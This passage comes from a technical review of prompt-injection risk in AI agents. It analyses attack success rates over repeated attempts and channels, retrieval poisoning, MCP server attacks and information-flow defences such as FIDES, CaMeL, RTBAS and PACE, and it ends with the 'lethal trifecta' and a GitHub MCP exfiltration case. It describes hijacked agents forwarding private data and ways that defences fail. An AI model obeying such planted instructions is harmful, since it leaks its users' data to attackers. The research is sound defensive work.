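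Tests that allow many attempts show how much this matters. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security company Gray Swan found that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Independence gives a good estimate for ten attempts and a very bad one for a hundred:

| Attempts | Measured | If independent | If 37% of targets never give way |
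|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The last column assumes that the test contained two kinds of target. On 63% of targets each attempt works 7.5% of the time, and on the other 37% no attempt ever works. The 63% and 7.5% were chosen to fit the first and last rows, so only the middle row tests the assumption, and many other mixtures would fit about as well. Still, this mixture shows how repeated attempts can stop helping, since most of the failures left after a hundred tries are on targets where another hundred wouldn't work either.

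Claude Opus 4.6 shows the same pattern. VentureBeat reported figures from the model's system card on attacks against an agent that operates a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached that level by the eighth. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. Both models are old, but the pattern matters more here than the exact rates.

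Channels are probably linked in a similar way. A model that refuses to forward private mail when an email asks it to may also refuse when a calendar invitation does. In their competition, Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked on many tasks and several families of models. They didn't test whether an attack that works through one channel also works through another, but an attacker with effective wording would try it on other channels. Links like these bring the total risk closer to that of the riskiest single channel. But an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than independence predicts, because later attempts are stronger than the first.

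A new channel helps attackers most when they had few chances to attack before. A public calendar helps strangers little if they can already send the assistant unlimited email, unless the model is more easily fooled by invitations than by emails. But if the assistant previously read only an internal chat, the calendar gives outsiders their first chance to attack it.

### The OpenClaw formula

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Security Engineering of OpenClaw*, propose a weighted sum for the agent that Zhao and colleagues tested. They divide the system into exposure vectors, such as network ports, the places where users install skills, and the interfaces that run tools. They define its attack surface as

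A = Σ Pᵢ × Iᵢ × γᵢ × λᵢ

where P is the probability that an attack through the vector succeeds, I is the share of the system's resources the attacker can then reach, γ is the gain in privilege, and λ is how long the vector stays exploitable. The formula goes into more detail about harm than the three-part formula for expected harm, but has no term for how often anybody attacks.

Each factor runs from 0 to 1, so a vector can add at most 1 and the total can't exceed the number of vectors. This makes the sum easy to compare with a plain count. But the researchers define γ as privilege after the attack divided by privilege before it, which is more than 1 whenever the attacker gains privilege. It therefore has to be scaled down, and the result depends on the maximum they choose. Because the factors multiply, a vector that somebody closes within an hour also adds almost nothing to the total, even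 if one attack in that hour could empty a cryptocurrency wallet.

The results don't include a value for A, but they do include entropy, which measures how evenly the risk is spread over the vectors. Entropy is zero if all the risk comes from one vector, and it increases as the risk is spread over more of them. It rose from 0.42 in normal use to 0.71 under attack. If the logarithms are natural, 0.71 is roughly the entropy of risk split equally between two vectors, regardless of how many vectors the system has.

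To combine several agents' attack surfaces (A), Jamshidi and colleagues put each A into the formula for the probability of at least one success. That formula takes probabilities as inputs, but A can exceed 1. Two agents with an A of 3 each would have a combined attack surface of 1 − (1 − 3)(1 − 3) = −3.

Their best-known result concerns the number of agents. In their setup, several agents receive the same task and a controller carries out an action if any of them proposes it. The reported chance of compromise rises from 0.24 with one agent to 0.86 with seven. They also report results for a stricter controller, which acts only if a majority of the agents propose the same action. The table compares both with what independence predicts if each agent gives in 24% of the time:

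| Agents | Any agent is enough: reported | Any agent is enough: predicted | Majority needed: reported | Majority needed: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| 7 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.06 |

Jamshidi and colleagues describe the figures for the first rule as observed, and report 800 trials for each configuration. They also say that the risk follows 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and the figures match this formula almost exactly. Such a close match is surprising because the formula assumes that agents are compromised independently, and they used only three language models. In a group of seven agents, at least three must share a model, and copies of one model facing the same attack would often be expected to be compromised together.

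The majority figures don't fit the same explanation. Three agents that each give in 24% of the time produce an average of 0.72 successes per trial. The reported figures imply an average of at least 0.57 + 0.33 = 0.90, because a trial in which a majority gave in contains at least two successes. So the agents can't have had a 24% rate in both experiments. Jamshidi and colleagues also report rates of 31%, 35% and 37% for the three models under attack. All are above the single-agent rate of 24%, so that rate must come from different trials or conditions.

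It is unclear from the published numbers how much of the rise to 0.86 was measured and how much follows from the formula, so they are safer to treat as an illustration of what independence would imply. They also count agents rather than channels. Seven agents that decide separately have seven chances to make a mistake, while an assistant with seven channels has one model that reads everything in a shared context.

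### Adding tools and servers

Experiments that change an agent's connections usually change several things at once. AgentDojo's tool filter, which stopped every attack in Sakib and colleagues' test, works by hiding tools. A hidden tool can be a source of untrusted input, a sink the attack needs to do harm, or both. An assistant without its mail tools can't read a planted email or forward anything. The filter may have stopped the attacks by hiding sources or sinks, so the result doesn't show what reducing the number of input channels alone would achieve.

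Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, varied the number of MCP servers connected to an agent. The servers gave the agent access to files, code repositories, a database and Slack, and the attacker always controlled one server. The language models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time with one server, 58.4% with two, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five.

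The attacker controlled only one server throughout, so these results don't isolate the effect of adding untrusted channels. The added servers were honest, but they gave the agent access to more data that an attacker could steal and more tools that an attacker could misuse, so the number of sinks grew along with the number of connections. With five servers, the attack also affected the operations of other servers 72.4% of the time. The figure for one server is the same as the rate that Maloyan and Namiot report elsewhere for instructions planted in a file or database record, so the mix of attacks may also have changed between the first row and the others.

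In another of their tests, the success rate of attacks depended on the rules for passing data between servers. When data could pass freely, attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time and the agent completed 94.2% of its tasks. When the user had to approve each transfer, the rates were 31.7% and 87.4%. A complete ban on transfers reduced successful attacks to 8.7%, but also reduced completed tasks to 61.8%. The servers stayed connected in all three cases, so a count of channels would have been the same.

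### Attacking several routes at once

*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024) comes closer to testing a combination rule. It measured attacks through three routes separately, then combined them in a mixed attack. Averaged over 13 older models, direct prompt injection succeeded 72.7% of the time, indirect injection through tool outputs 27.6%, and poisoned memory 7.9%. The mixed attack succeeded 84.3% of the time.

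Applying the independence formula to each model and averaging the results gives 79%, somewhat below the measured figure. But the success rates for direct and indirect injection are averages over five wordings, so a mixed attack that used a stronger wording would have an advantage. The benchmark's tests of defences include another set of success rates for undefended agents, 78.4% for direct injection and 28.0% for indirect. With those rates, the formula predicts 84%, almost exactly the measured figure, and its prediction for every model is within eight percentage points of the measured rate.

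This is the best support for independence among these experiments, though it is limited. Direct injection doesn't use an untrusted channel, and it accounts for most of the successes, so the other routes could add little. For Llama 3 70B, the mixed attack succeeded less often than direct injection alone (85.5% against 86.2%). That couldn't happen if each attack worked as well in the mixture as it did by itself, but sampling error or the choice of wording could explain such a small gap.

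### Several poisoned documents

Researchers have varied the number of poisoned inputs more carefully in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system fetches documents and a language model uses them to answer a question. The attacker usually wants a particular wrong answer, so the attack succeeds when the model bases its answer on a false document rather than following an instruction. The documents also come through one channel, but these studies can still show whether poisoned inputs act independently.

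*TriShieldRAG* (2026) tested a system with three layers of defence, which retrieved five documents for each of 100 questions. With no poisoned documents, it gave the attacker's answer to two questions by mistake. The last row of the table assumes that each poisoned document has the same independent effect as the first:

| Poisoned documents out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
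| Attacker's answer given | 2% | 13% | 42% | 60% | 81% | 99% |
| If independent | 2% | 13% | 23% | 31% | 39% | 46% |

With five poisoned documents, the measured rate is more than twice what independence predicts, and it exceeds the 57% sum of the individual rates. The upper limit given earlier still holds because it uses each input's chance of success with the others present, and adding documents changes that chance. A second false document supports the first and replaces a true one. The same could happen to an agent that reads a false request in an email and then finds a matching calendar entry, though this experiment doesn't test that.

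In other systems, the risk grows more slowly than it would if each input had an independent chance of succeeding. *MIRAGE* (2025) added one to five poisoned documents to a collection used to answer biomedical questions. Going from one document to five raised the success rate from 78.3% to 90.2% for attacks on single facts, and from 46.8% to 53.9% for a broader kind of attack. With independence, five documents would succeed more than 99% of the time for the first kind and about 96% for the second. One reason for the gap may be that the system doesn't retrieve every document the attacker adds.

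In *InceptionRAG* (2026), a single set of poisoned documents succeeded more than 91% of the time on two collections of questions, and adding more made little difference. On a third collection, where it was harder to get the documents retrieved, extra copies helped considerably. Both results fit the p(1 − R) rule at least roughly, since extra documents can add less risk when the existing risk is already high.

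Honest inputs also affect the risk. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, a 2026 paper on detecting poisoned documents, notes that adding true documents to a fixed number of poisoned ones may weaken an attack by supplying competing evidence. Maloyan and Namiot found that honest servers made attacks more successful. Both can be true, because an honest server gives the agent more tools for carrying out a planted instruction rather than evidence that contradicts it.

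An attacker can also design a planted instruction to work despite the other text the model reads. *ObliInjection* (2025) poisoned one source among many without knowing the order in which the model would read them. A simple attack succeeded 22% of the time on average when the model read six news articles, and 6% when it read 100 product reviews. An attack optimised to work in any order succeeded about 99% of the time in both cases. The tasks differed in more than the number of sources, so this isn't a clean test of dilution, but it suggests that an owner shouldn't rely on harmless text to stop a planted instruction from working.

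The order in which an agent reads its channels can also affect the risk. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) placed the same kind of attack in the first, second, third, fourth or fifth tool output that GPT-4o-mini received. Success fell from 60% at the first position to 20%, 10%, 0% and 0% at the later ones, with 20 trials at each position. The zeros may partly reflect an agent that had already finished its work. The exact rates are uncertain with so few trials, but a drop from 12 successes to none is unlikely to be chance. A new channel that makes the agent read its email later in the task could therefore change the success rate of attacks through email, as well as adding a new route for attacks.

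### An experiment on the number of channels alone

None of these experiments changes only the number of untrusted channels. The tool filter removes sinks, the extra servers add them, and the retrieval studies add documents to one channel. *Agent Security Bench* attacks several routes together, but doesn't report results for every combination.

A suitable experiment would keep the model, agent program, tools, user's task and attacker's goal fixed. The task would require the agent to read five channels, such as an email, a web page, a file, a chat message and a repository issue. Researchers would plant the attack in every combination of channels, from none to all five, for a total of 32. They would put harmless text of the same length in the clean channels and randomize the reading order. For each combination, they would record whether any attack succeeded and which channel it came through,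 then compare the results with the maximum, the sum and the independence formula.

The number of runs needed to tell the predictions apart depends on how close they are. For email and the to-do list with GPT-5.3-Codex, the maximum is 34%, the prediction under independence is 47% and the sum is 54%. If the separate rates were known exactly, about 100 runs would usually distinguish independence from the maximum, and about 420 would distinguish it from the sum. Running all 32 combinations 420 times each would take 13,440 runs, slightly fewer than the 14,560 in Ying and colleagues' test of 16 channels.

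A second version would keep one poisoned channel and add clean ones that the agent can only read. The clean channels give the agent no new way to do harm, so any change in the attack's success rate would come from the extra text or the longer task. A third version would give the attacker a fixed number of attempts to divide among the channels. If the success rate still rose with the number of channels, the attacker would be gaining from the choice of routes and not just from extra attempts.

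## Tracing untrusted data to the actions it can influence

A planted instruction does the most harm when the agent can act on it. In the office assistant, data from every channel can influence every action by default, but designers can block some of these routes. The program around the model can record where each piece of data came from and refuse actions that depend on data from a source that isn't allowed to influence them. Two agents with the same channels can therefore carry very different risks, depending on which actions each channel can still influence.

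### Taint tracking and label lattices

Taint tracking follows untrusted data through an ordinary program in three steps. It marks data from an untrusted source, copies the mark to anything the program computes from that data, and checks for the mark when data reaches a sensitive operation, called a sink. In examples from *Harnessing the Power of LLM to Support Binary Taint Analysis* (2023), if the variable a is tainted, then b = a taints b, and e = b + 1 taints e. Overwriting a with a constant removes its mark. A check can also make data safe. For example, if a program has confirmed that b is small, b + 1 can't overflow. Many tools raise false alarms because they ignore such checks, which come in too many kinds to handle easily.

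In 1976 Dorothy Denning replaced the single mark with a lattice of labels. The labels are ordered by how restrictive they are, and any two have a join, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. An output takes the join of its inputs' labels. If the only labels are "trusted" and "untrusted", one untrusted input makes the output untrusted.

Labels can also be lists of people, as Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. If Ann, Ben and Cho may read one document, and Ben, Cho and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cho may read a summary of both. For lists of possible writers, the summary's list includes everyone on either document's list. If Ann could have written one document and Dee the other, either could have influenced the summary.

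*SPA* (2026) describes a defence for agents that work across many requests and sets out two classic rules for using such labels. Under the Bell–LaPadula rule, secrets mustn't flow to people who aren't allowed to see them. Under Biba's integrity rule, untrusted data mustn't influence actions that need trusted inputs. For example, a stranger's email may appear in a report marked as untrusted, but it mustn't determine who receives a payment.

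The strictest form of either rule is noninterference, which holds if changing only the untrusted inputs never changes an action that should depend only on trusted data. For a language model, whose output is partly random, the probability of each such action must stay the same.

Few practical systems enforce full noninterference. TaintDroid, a 2010 system for Android phones, marks private data such as the phone's location and checks whether apps send marked data over the network. It tracks data that an app copies or combines, but misses some of what an observer could infer. For example, an app that sends "hello" only when the phone is at a certain address reveals the phone's location in an unmarked message. Costa and colleagues accept the same compromise for secrets in their agent, because full noninterference would prevent the agent from taking almost any public action after reading something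 private.

Planted instructions, however, usually work through this indirect influence. An attacker may not care how an email is worded as long as the agent sends it. Systems for agents therefore label the decision to call a tool as well as the data passed to the tool.

### Labels in an agent's context

A program's code shows which inputs an output depends on, but a language model provides no such record. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *RTBAS* that any item in an agent's history could influence its next tool call. The safe rule is therefore to label each output with the join of all the labels in the context. Under this rule, once the agent reads one untrusted item, everything it does afterward is labeled untrusted, even work unrelated to that item.

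The same problem occurs in programming languages that keep one label for a whole computation. *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems* (2015) gives an example in which code that has read a secret can no longer write even the number 42 to a public channel. The label can gradually rise until the program can't do anything useful, which is called label creep.

Suppose the office assistant's user asks it to run a script that updates a budget, then look up a hotel's cancellation terms and email them to the team. The user wrote the script and the budget, and only the user and their manager may read the budget. The assistant follows two rules adapted from *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). It may run code only if everything in its context is trusted. It may send email if everything in its context is trusted, or if all the recipients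 may read everything in that context.

| Step | Trust label afterwards | Who may read the context | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the user's request | Trusted | Everyone | Allowed |
| Open the script and budget | Trusted | User and manager | Allowed |
| Run the script | Trusted | User and manager | Allowed |
| Open the hotel's web page | Untrusted | User and manager | Allowed |
| Email the terms to the team | Untrusted | User and manager | Stopped |

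The email would contain only the hotel's terms, but the labels don't show that. It is labeled untrusted because of the web page and restricted to the budget's permitted readers, so it fails both parts of the email rule.

If the assistant looks up the hotel first, the results are reversed. The context is untrusted when it emails the team, but the email goes out because anyone may read a web page and the assistant hasn't opened the budget yet. The script then fails because the context is no longer trusted. Reading ten travel sites instead of one wouldn't change the table, because the safe rule treats ten untrusted channels the same as one. The result depends on whether the assistant reads any of them before a consequential action, meaning one with side effects that could do harm.

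Separate contexts would let the assistant finish both jobs. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a subagent can read an untrusted page and keep using tools, within the limits of its new label. *APPA* (2026) keeps a separate label for each branch of the work, so what one branch reads doesn't restrict the others. Separation fails if the program drops a label, because text from one request can remain in the context for the next. *SPA* therefore carries labels over from one request to the next.

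The safe rule prevents the agent from completing many tasks. Costa and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the simulated environment used in several of the earlier experiments. In the Slack suite, the agent completed 93.3% of tasks without the rule and 20.0% with it. Most of the designs below are meant to let the agent complete some of those lost tasks without allowing planted text to determine its actions.

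### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

*System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) describes an early design called f-secure. A language model, the planner, plans one step at a time, and a program with fixed rules, the executor, carries out each step. A security monitor labels the results and shows the planner only the trusted ones, with a reference in place of each untrusted one. The planner can tell the executor to summarise an untrusted result or send it to somebody, but never reads the result itself.

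In one test, the user asked the agent to read emails about company budgets and notify the manager if any budget exceeded $1,000. The search found two messages from colleagues, with budgets of $724 and $1,024, and one from an attacker who wanted all the budgets. The monitor labelled each message separately, so the planner saw the two real budgets but not the attacker's message. If the monitor had labelled the search results as a whole, it would have hidden the budgets too.

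Wu and colleagues prove a form of noninterference for this design, meaning that for a given request, changing the untrusted data can't change the probability of any sequence of steps. In InjecAgent's basic setting, planted instructions succeeded between 17.4% and 51.6% of the time against an ordinary agent, depending on which of four models it used, and never against f-secure. This is unsurprising, because the researchers labelled every tool output in that test as untrusted and the planner never read any of them. In separate tests of ordinary tool use, GPT-4 Turbo did at least as well with f-secure as without it, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on tasks with several tools fell from 80% to 60%. Kolluri and colleagues object that the working version, unlike the formal model, still lets untrusted data influence plans indirectly.

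In 2023, Willison proposed a pattern in which a quarantined model without tools reads untrusted text, so that the privileged model that can use tools never has to. CaMeL, published by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues in 2025, builds on this pattern and has the planner write a whole program from the user's request. Results pass through the program as variables, and a policy restricts what they may influence. According to Kolluri and colleagues, the plan can't depend on what the tools return. CaMeL can forward a document it hasn't read, but it can't carry out the tasks it finds in a to-do list.

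This is harder for an agent that operates a computer, because the plan has to allow for whatever might appear on the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the method by preparing many branches in advance. Its plans average 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. A model's judgement decides an average of 24.2 of those branches. An attacker who controls something on the screen can't add a branch but might influence which one runs.

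FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, is more flexible. It hides a result in a variable only if showing it would make the context's label more restrictive. The planner can still open the variable, but doing so taints everything that follows. It can also query a quarantined model and limit the form of the answer.

For example, the user might ask FIDES to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. The quarantined model reads the emails and may answer only yes or no. The planner sees the answer, then passes the meeting's details to the calendar tool in a variable it never opens. A hostile email could put a false meeting on the calendar, but a yes-or-no answer can't carry an instruction to forward the mailbox. FIDES adds each answer's type to the answer's label, so a policy can accept one untrusted bit and refuse untrusted free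 text.

The table shows the share of tasks completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack:

| Design | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Safe rule with policy | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovers many of the lost tasks in three suites. In the travel suite, the policy let many tools run in an untrusted context as long as no secrets leaked, so the safe rule didn't reduce the number of tasks completed, and GPT-4o's trouble with variables made FIDES perform worse. A stronger model, o1, used the variables better.

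With the policy on, FIDES stopped every attack that violated the policy. With it off, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, whose planner sometimes opened variables unnecessarily. But the labels in this test were unusually good, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The owner of a real agent can't label fields this way because they don't know which ones future attacks will use.

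### Estimating which text mattered

Other designs try to identify which parts of the context influenced an output. A method by Siddiqui and colleagues, called permissive label propagation, looks for a smaller set of inputs that gives a comparable answer, then generates the answer again from those alone. The new answer can safely take the less restrictive label because it was generated without the other inputs. According to Zhong and colleagues, this can need 16 to 64 extra model calls for a lattice with four to six levels. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) adds that the method calculates labels but doesn't enforce any rules about them.

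Zhong and colleagues built RTBAS to do both more efficiently. Before each step, a screener predicts which passages the agent will need. The screener is either a second language model or a small classifier that uses how a model distributes its attention over the text. RTBAS joins the labels of the chosen passages and removes any text whose label is more restrictive than the joined label. It then checks the joined label against the policy for the proposed tool call. If the call would break the policy, RTBAS asks the user whether to allow it.

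RTBAS removes the text that the screener judges irrelevant, so a wrong prediction doesn't break the guarantee. If the screener wrongly excludes a web page, the page can't influence the next step. The agent may fail its task, but it won't follow an instruction hidden in that page while the step is labeled trusted. If the screener wrongly keeps the page, the whole step becomes untrusted and the user may get an unnecessary question.

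On AgentDojo without attacks, the language-model version lowered task completion by 10% and the attention version by 7.4%. Completion fell much further on Slack tasks, to 22% and 33%, because they often involve reading a website and acting on its contents. The test skipped any call that needed approval, so completion would have been higher with a user who granted it. The screeners roughly doubled the cost and time of each banking task.

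*GIF* (2026) estimates a passage's influence by calculating how much small changes to it would change the model's output. If the method can certify that no information flowed from the passage to the output, the output doesn't need to carry the passage's label. The guarantee covers only small changes to the text the model read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes graded labels that show how much information an output carries about each input. A designer would then have to decide how much untrusted influence to allow, and even a single bit can be enough to trigger a payment.

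### Planning around the labels

Most of these systems check a plan the model made without access to the rules. Kolluri and colleagues built a version of FIDES called Prudentia, which gives the planner the current label of its context and each tool's policy. Before opening an untrusted variable, the planner must explain why it needs to and list the tool calls it expects to make afterwards.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse data, which means vouching for its contents. Suppose a colleague's email contains a to-do list with ten items, each needing a consequential tool call. The user has to approve all ten calls if the agent reads the email without an endorsement, but endorsing the email first means the calls need no further approval.

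Kolluri and colleagues measured how many approvals and endorsements each design needed for the AgentDojo tasks it completed. An ordinary agent had to ask before every consequential call, and the other designs only when a call broke the policy. These are their results with GPT-5:

| Design | Tasks completed with unlimited questions | Tasks completed with no questions | Total questions |
|---|---|---|---|
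| Ordinary agent | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Safe rule | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

All the designs can use the same data sources and tools, but Prudentia needs less than a fifth as many questions as FIDES. The difference comes from what the planner reads and when. Prudentia uses more computation, however. With GPT-4o, an average banking task cost 0.4 cents under the safe rule, 1.5 cents with FIDES and 3.9 cents with Prudentia. Kolluri and colleagues have not tried to reduce Prudentia's cost but expect that they could.

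### Cutting paths at the tool call

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) represents the agent's data, resources and tool calls as a graph. Whenever the agent proposes a call, PACE searches the graph for a path from untrusted or secret data to an unsafe effect. If it finds one, it calculates the set of links with the lowest total weight that would break the path if cut. It can't cut links from earlier calls, because those calls have already happened, so in practice it usually blocks the new call.

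A path shows that untrusted data could influence an action, but not whether the user wanted the action. PACE therefore makes a second check, which compares the call's concrete effects with what the user's request authorised. It looks at such things as the operation, the resource and the budget. Li and colleagues tested the two checks separately and together on Qwen-3.8-27B, with a third component that adjusts or repairs calls at the tool boundary in the complete version. AgentDyn and PASB are two other benchmarks for agents:

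| Checks used | AgentDojo: attacks / tasks | AgentDyn: attacks / tasks | PASB: attacks / tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% / 76.8% | 25.0% / 66.7% | 41.4% / 100% |
| Paths only | 0.0% / 13.6% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 31.0% / 0.0% |
| Effects only | 0.0% / 64.6% | 1.7% / 36.7% | 0.0% / 100% |
| Complete PACE | 0.0% / 67.2% | 0.0% / 33.3% | 0.0% / 100% |

Checking paths alone stopped nearly all useful work and still let 31% of attacks through on PASB. Checking effects alone did almost as well as the complete system. On the full AgentDojo benchmark with three models, PACE reduced the highest success rate for any group of attacks from 48–100% to 0–8.1%. Task scores fell by at most 2.92 percentage points across the full benchmarks.

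The proof covers a version in which the final call must respect the cut. Li and colleagues tested a different version, which can restore a blocked call if its effects look authorised. This recovers many tasks but reopens the path. The theorem about paths doesn't cover the restored calls, so the tested version's low attack rates are experimental results.

Li and colleagues also reran some older designs on the newer models. Against CaMeL, the highest success rate for any group of AgentDojo attacks was 0.3% with Qwen, 28.1% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and 36.1% with GPT-5.6 Luna. On WASP, which tests web-browsing agents, attacks against FIDES succeeded between 23.8% and 40.5% of the time, more often than with no defence. Kolluri and colleagues reported no successful attacks on WASP with Prudentia and said FIDES would do about as well.

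It is unclear why the results differ so much. In their WASP test, Kolluri and colleagues hid all user-written text in variables and treated seven browser actions, including clicking and typing, as consequential. A different choice of labels or actions could leave open the paths that the attacks use. Benchmarks can also count an attack as successful even when the policy allows it or has already stopped it, as Costa and colleagues found when they checked their AgentDojo results by hand. A proof about a design doesn't show that someone else's installation of it meets the proof's assumptions.

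### What labels can't prevent

All these guarantees depend on correct labels. In one of Zhong and colleagues' tests, RTBAS didn't track a possible planted instruction in text labelled as the user's own. Tools can also lose labels. If one tool can send private messages and another returns sent messages as public data, an agent that sends itself a secret can read it back as public text. The customer database with a public comments form would cause the same problem for trust labels.

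Tool descriptions are an even larger gap. Both Costa et al. and Kolluri et al. assume that they are trustworthy. Since some models are very vulnerable to attacks through descriptions, an agent that loads tools from strangers' servers may label its most vulnerable channel as trusted. *APPA* handles unlabeled tools more cautiously by keeping a list of sources whose labels are not yet settled, but this doesn't help when someone has supplied a wrong label.

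Even with perfect labels, an attacker can do harm without changing which actions the agent takes. In Costa and colleagues' example, the user wants the agent to send a colleague a summary of three emails, one of which contains an instruction for the quarantined model to write an empty summary. The agent still sends the right kind of message to the right person, but its contents are useless. A false price on a supplier's list could reach a report in the same way. A stricter policy could also require the contents to be trusted, but then the agent couldn't summarise strangers' email.

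When a policy is too strict for a task, most designs ask the user. Zhong and colleagues used 37 tasks involving private data to test how well RTBAS chooses when to ask. Asking before every call led to needless questions in 11 tasks. RTBAS reduced that number to three with the language-model screener and six with the attention screener, but each version failed to ask in four tasks where it should have.

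People who see many requests for approval may stop reading them. In a test by Wu and colleagues, an older system called SecGPT presented a hijacked email as a normal request, the user approved it, and the budgets went to the attacker. Kolluri and colleagues tested without real users and assumed that people would approve harmless calls and reject malicious ones, so their results show how many questions users would face under each design but not how often they would answer correctly. Endorsement makes a mistake more serious, because a user who overlooks one hidden line in the to-do email approves all ten actions at once.

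An attacker may also try to make the agent remove a label. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a small formal language for agent programs, prevents this by keeping the result of an endorsement untrusted if untrusted data influenced the decision to endorse. The rule doesn't help if the user wrongly endorses something.

### Measures based on paths and labels

Counting open paths is a natural alternative to counting channels. An open path is a pair of a source and a sink for which the policy lets untrusted data from the source influence a call to the sink. The office assistant has five channels and two main sinks, sending email and running code, so without a policy it has ten open paths:

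| Policy | Open paths with five channels | With a sixth channel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 12 |
| Running code needs a trusted context | 5 | 6 |
| Running code and sending email both need a trusted context | 0 | 0 |
| No policy, with payments as a third sink | 15 | 18 |

The channel count rises from five to six in every row. The path count also rises when the assistant gains a sink, and it shows when a policy has made an additional channel harmless with respect to these actions. If the owner wrongly labels the sixth channel as trusted, the 0 in the third row should be 2.

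Open paths still need weights, because an email from a stranger and a monthly price list don't attract the same number of attacks. The earlier formula for expected harm extends to them:

expected harm = sum over open paths of (hostile attempts through the channel × share that trigger the sink × average harm through the sink)

The share of attacks that succeed now depends on the sink as well as the channel. This is an improvement, since Sakib and colleagues found that success varied greatly with the attacker's goal. It also requires more testing, because the assistant without a policy would need ten success rates instead of five. A path that ends in a request for approval is only partly open, so its weight should include the chance that the user approves a malicious call.

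The other measure is the share of consequential tool calls that an agent makes under an untrusted label. Unlike a count of paths, this share depends on the order of the agent's steps. If the assistant runs its script before opening the hotel's page, it makes one of its two consequential calls under an untrusted label. If it opens the page first, it makes both under that label, though the policy may still allow the email.

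Kolluri and colleagues don't report this share, but their figures give a rough lower limit. The ordinary agent asked about every consequential call, while the agent with the safe rule asked only about calls that broke the policy. Both completed the same proportion of tasks. Dividing the second agent's total number of calls asked about by the first agent's gives 66% for GPT-4o, 67% for o3-mini, 71% for o4-mini and 78% for GPT-5. The true shares could be higher, because the policy lets an agent send data from an untrusted context if the recipients may read it. The figures cover only completed tasks, and the GPT-5 totals varied a lot between runs.

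Li and colleagues come closest to reporting open paths. On AgentDyn, PACE proposed a cut for 5,842 of the 6,647 calls it examined, so 88% of them had a path from untrusted or secret data to an unsafe effect. They report this figure to explain how PACE behaves, not to measure risk. It would be a poor measure of risk by itself, since many of those calls were exactly what the user had asked for. A more useful count would leave out paths that can only lead to effects the user has authorised.

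Two other studies measure related quantities, but neither uses them to measure an agent's exposure. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* reports an average of 21.4 links between data and later steps in its plans, against 1.2 in CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo, as a description of how complex the plans are. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai and Wen (2026) built a benchmark of 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks to test whether a tracker can detect that data from a source influenced a sink. Their tracker, NeuroTaint, also looks for reworded data, influence on decisions, and data that returns later through memory. It detected far more of these flows than FIDES did, but it analyzes logs afterwards, while FIDES has to decide before each call.

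*An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (2019) measures how far labels spread in ordinary software by tracking a label creep ratio as programs run. The programs' peak ratios averaged 20%, partly because the policies targeted specific known flaws, and stricter tracking produced more creep. Under the safe rule, an agent's context goes from fully trusted to fully untrusted in a single step, so this ratio would mainly show when that step occurs.

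None of these studies reports a count of open paths for a deployed agent or uses the share of untrusted calls to compare agents' attack surfaces. An owner could estimate the share without installing any of the designs, using a log of the agent's ordinary tasks, a trust label for each channel and a list of consequential tools. For each task, the owner finds the first untrusted read and counts the consequential calls before and after it. Text left over from an earlier task counts as an untrusted read at the start, so almost every call in a long conversation may count as untrusted.

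## Counting dangerous combinations of capabilities

An open path joins one source to one sink. That is enough to describe a planted instruction that deletes a file, but to steal data, an attacker also needs the agent to have access to something worth stealing. Two widely cited rules are therefore based on whether an agent has every capability an attack needs, rather than on the number of channels.

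### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025 Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to three capabilities: "access to your private data", "exposure to untrusted content" and "the ability to externally communicate" in a way that could carry the data out. An agent with all three can read a planted instruction, fetch the data and send it to the attacker, but an agent missing any one of them can't complete the theft.

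A single connection can give an agent all three capabilities. GitHub's official server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, let an agent read bug reports that anyone could post, open the user's private repositories and publish proposed code changes. An attacker could post a bug report containing instructions, and the agent would copy private data into a proposed change.

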